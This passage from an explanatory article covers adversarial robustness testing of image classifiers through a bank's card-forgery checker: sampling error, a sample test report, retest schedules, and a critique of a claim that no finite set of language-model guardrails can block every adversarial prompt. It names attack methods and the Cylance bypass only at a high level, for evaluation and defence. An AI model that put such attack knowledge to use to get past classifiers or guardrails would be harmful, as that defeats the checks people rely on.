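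A company can also use several cheaper safeguards. It can require a credit card or a security key before anyone may query the classifier, add human-written rules, and retrain regularly so that prepared attacks stop working. It can also have experts relabel a random sample of predictions to estimate an upper limit on the share that are unnoticed attacks. If 400 randomly chosen predictions include no successful attack, the true share of successful attacks is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence.

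Raff and colleagues set out important exceptions to their own argument. When a company ships its classifier to customers, attackers can get a copy too and take it apart. Researchers did this with the antivirus product Cylance and found text that made malicious files look harmless. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in that case. They also recommend it for high-risk models at banks, government bodies and companies whose models go into other companies' products.

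For a typical company, the case against giving up clean accuracy for robustness is strong, but the evidence that attacks are rare is weaker, because a victim may never notice a successful one. Attacks are also likely to take less effort as coding agents do more of the work.

The test is still worth running. A robust model is less accurate on clean inputs for as long as it is in use, while measuring an ordinary model's robustness takes some computing and staff time and leaves its clean accuracy unchanged. The test also replaces guesses in the calculation with measurements. If the ordinary model rejects most altered forgeries when the bank's query limit is in force, the limit may be enough protection. If the model accepts nearly all of them, the bank knows that it is safe only as long as attackers don't try.

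### How precise the percentages are

A robust accuracy measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy as a fraction. For 60% on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.55 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about twice that, or ±3 points. The interval is ±1 point with 10,000 images and nearly ±10 with 100.

Sampling error matters most when a classifier scores close to the required minimum. If the rule requires 60% accuracy and the classifier scores exactly 60% on 1,000 images, its accuracy on all similar images is about as likely to be below 60% as above it. To be 95% confident that this accuracy exceeds 60%, the developer needs about 626 correct labels out of 1,000.

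On one set of 1,000 ImageNet images, the robust networks ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L scored 60.1% and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a difference of 22 images. To judge whether the difference is real, the tester should count the images that only one of the networks got right. If Swin-L alone was right on 60 and ConvNeXt-L alone on 38, the difference has an interval of about ±1.9 points and is probably real. If the counts were 150 and 128, the interval would be ±3.3 points and the order could easily be due to chance.

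These intervals cover only the choice of images. If the attack is too weak, testing more images just measures the wrong figure more precisely.

### Robust classifiers and human categories

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers that ignore tiny changes to an image also categorize images as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, such as one that the first labelled a lion and the second a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, giving ten judgements per picture.

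Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the choices that involved it, no better than chance. The other participants' majority answer predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near 50% even for pictures on which all ten people gave the same answer.

The average was about 50% by design, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and so exactly one of them matched each person's choice. An individual classifier could still have done much better than the others, but none did.

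A comparison with 17 other robust models avoids this problem, because Reznik and colleagues did not use those models to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people detectably more often.

The pictures were artificial, covered only eight classes, and came from a search for disagreements, so the study doesn't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. But it gives developers a reason not to treat robust accuracy as evidence of human-like judgement. Adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only within a small distance of its training images. If a product will receive unusual inputs, the developer needs a separate test with human labels.

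### A sample test report

Owotogbe and colleagues want a robustness report to cover the system and data, the findings, their limits, the remaining risks, and what is needed to repeat the test. They also want developers to compare other properties, such as accuracy and cost, before and after any change that improves robustness. A report on the bank's card checker could fit on one page. All its figures are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

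| Result | Robust version 3.2 | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine cards accepted, no attack | 97.0% ± 1.1 | 98.5% ± 0.8 |
| Forged cards rejected, no attack | 96.0% ± 1.2 | 98.0% ± 0.9 |
| Forged cards rejected, realistic forger | 91.0% ± 1.8 | 62.0% ± 3.0 |
| Genuine cards still accepted, worst case at 2, 4 and 8/255 | 88%, 76%, 49% | 3%, 0%, 0% |
| Forged cards still rejected, worst case at 2, 4 and 8/255 | 84%, 70%, 41% | 1%, 0%, 0% |

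| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2 as released, including resizing and compression of uploads |
| Test data | 1,000 genuine and 1,000 forged cards, none used in training |
| Realistic forger | Home-made copy of the classifier; 100 queries per forgery; sees only "accepted" or "rejected" |
| Worst-case attacks | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Carlini-Wagner losses, FAB, Square Attack, and five days of work by an outside tester; code, settings and random seeds archived |
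| Checks on the attacks | Accuracy falls to 0% with an unlimited budget; doubling the steps changes no result by more than 0.3 points |
| Proven minimum | None |
| Minimums, set before training | Genuine cards accepted: 95%. Forged cards rejected: 94%. Forged cards rejected under the realistic attack: 88%. The lower end of each interval must meet the minimum |
| Break-even | About two attacked forgeries per 10,000 uploads |
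| Not tested | Printed cards shown to a live camera, patches, tampering with training data |
| Decision | Release version 3.2 with the query limit in force |

The break-even figure uses separate costs for the two kinds of error. Suppose rechecking a genuine card costs €5, an accepted forgery costs €2,000, and 10,000 uploads normally include ten unaltered forgeries. The robust version wrongly rejects 1.5% more of the genuine cards, which costs about €750. It also accepts 2% more of the unaltered forgeries, which has an expected cost of €400. It is 29 percentage points more likely to reject an attacked forgery, which saves €580 on average per attacked forgery. The robust version therefore recovers the extra €1,150 if the 10,000 uploads include two attacked forgeries.

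The ordinary version fails the realistic test, but it might pass with a stricter query limit. The bank could test that before accepting the loss of clean accuracy.

### When to test again

Owotogbe and colleagues call for a new assessment at planned intervals and after important changes, including the discovery of new attacks. Not every change requires the full test.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
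| Retraining, a new architecture or a change in numerical precision | Everything |
| New resizing or compression software, or an update to a supplier's component | Clean accuracy and all attacks on the complete system |
| Leaked weights or a higher query limit | The realistic attack, with the attacker's new knowledge or limit |
| A new attack method, or an altered card that got through | The new attack on the released version; the clean accuracy still holds |
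| More attacks than expected in the audited sample | The break-even calculation |
| A fixed date, such as every six months | Everything, with newly collected cards |

Owotogbe and colleagues also want developers to monitor released systems against preset thresholds and to be able to stop a release or return to an earlier version. An earlier version may have the same weakness, so the bank should test it with adversarial attacks before switching back.

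NIST argued in June 2026 that developers should replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. NIST based this on a proof by one of its scientists, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which builds on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof. Vassilev concludes that no finite set of guardrails, the rules that block prohibited prompts to a language model, can stop every adversarial prompt.

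The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". Suppose a checker could verify such a statement for a very large n. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a pair that the checker accepts, and output that prompt. But this program would be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement. So for any fixed checker, there are true statements of this kind that it can't verify.

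The inference from this result to security is doubtful. The unprovable statements are about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about that. A system that refuses every prompt is useless, but it needs only one rule and blocks every attack. The result also does not rule out image classifiers that are robust within a fixed perturbation budget, since verifiers already prove robustness for many individual images.

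Published defences for classifiers have repeatedly failed against newer attacks, which is the better argument for continued testing. NIST's practical advice applies to classifiers regardless of the proof. NIST recommends having teams constantly look for new attacks, updating systems to fix the weaknesses they find, and planning how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The bank could, for example, delay large transfers from newly opened accounts, so that an accepted forgery costs it much less than €2,000.
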